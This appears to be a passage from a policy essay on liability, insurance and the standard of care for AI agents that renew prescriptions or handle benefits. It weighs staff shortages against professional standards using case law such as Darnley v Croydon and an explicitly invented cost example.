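Insurers can also encourage better supervision. An insurer could charge the benefits office less if a person approves every stopped payment, or refuse to cover an agent that keeps no records. To set a fair price, the insurer needs to know how often the agent fails. Even if the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot produced no errors, the true rate could still be about 240 in 100,000 renewals. An insurer that can't tell whether the rate is 240 or 24 may charge for the higher one or refuse cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers,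 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Employers should therefore check that an existing policy still covers decisions that an agent now makes.

Insurance can weaken an employer's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for much of the harm. This happens mainly when the premium doesn't depend on how careful the employer is. The problem is likely to be worst in the first years, before insurers have enough claims data to tell careful employers from careless ones.

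### Should a shortage lower the standard of care?

All these claims depend in some way on how good the agent's work should have been. The argument for a lower standard is that some patients would otherwise get no care. If an agent injures fewer people than a three-week wait does, a rule that drives it off the market will cause more injuries. The law already makes some allowance for scarcity. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that a physician's duty depends partly on the facilities, staff and equipment reasonably available, so a rural doctor is not negligent for failing to use a scanner that the county does not have.

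The case for the professional's standard is that a patient who needs a blood thinner faces the same dangers whether or not the county has enough doctors. A lower standard would give the worst protection to people who already have the worst service. It would also reward employers for shortages they could have prevented, including the one the IRS created by cutting its staff.

Suppose, with invented figures, that delay injures 12 patients per 100,000 renewals, an agent injures five, and careful doctors would injure two. If courts compare the agent with delay, the company pays nothing and has no financial reason to prevent the three injuries that doctors would have avoided. If courts compare it with a doctor, the company pays for about three injuries. At $200,000 each, that is $600,000, or $6 a renewal. A service that charges $4 would have to charge about $10, which is still far less than a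 $39 video visit. The company would then save $2 a renewal for each injury it prevented per 100,000 renewals, so it would have a financial reason to make the agent safer.

On these figures, the professional's standard is clearly better, because the service survives and injured patients get compensation. The standard becomes harder to defend if damages are so high, or patients so poor, that the service closes and the 12 injuries return. Even then, a fund could compensate injured patients. When lawsuits drove American vaccine manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault and is financed by a tax on each dose. In the example, a levy of $10 a renewal would compensate all five injured patients. A state that wants a cheap service for counties without doctors could pay the levy itself. The levy should rise with the number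 of injuries, or the company will lose its reason to prevent them.

Courts have so far been more willing to excuse an overworked individual than the organisation that overworked them. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held trainee doctors to the standard of the post they filled, not of their own experience. One judge added that courts should be slow to find negligence when an emergency forces a doctor to do too many things at once. Another thought a health authority could itself be liable if it failed to provide doctors skilled enough for the treatment it offered. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a mother waited about an hour for a specialist to deliver her second twin, and the same court found the authority liable because the hospital's system for calling specialists was inadequate.

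*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) involved work closer to what agencies now give to software. A receptionist in an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court accepted that pressure on emergency departments can be relevant in deciding whether staff took reasonable care, but it found the hospital trust negligent because giving accurate information would not have required more staff. For the same reason, an agency whose chatbot gives callers the wrong waiting time would struggle to use a staff shortage as a defence.

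Legislators have occasionally gone further than the courts. In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, New York gave hospitals and nursing homes broad immunity from negligence claims, including claims over decisions caused by staffing shortages. The state repealed the law a year later, after critics said it protected nursing homes from the consequences of poor care. The immunity was a temporary response to an emergency, whereas a benefits office that assigns one supervisor 400 actions every working day has planned that workload.

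None of these cases involved an AI agent, but they suggest how courts could take account of a shortage without lowering the standard for the work. A court could judge the decision to use an agent against the realistic alternatives, and accept that a clinic acted reasonably if its patients would otherwise have waited three weeks. It could then judge each prescription renewal by what a competent professional would have done. The clinic would still be liable if the agent failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about bleeding, because the shortage of doctors did not prevent the agent from asking.
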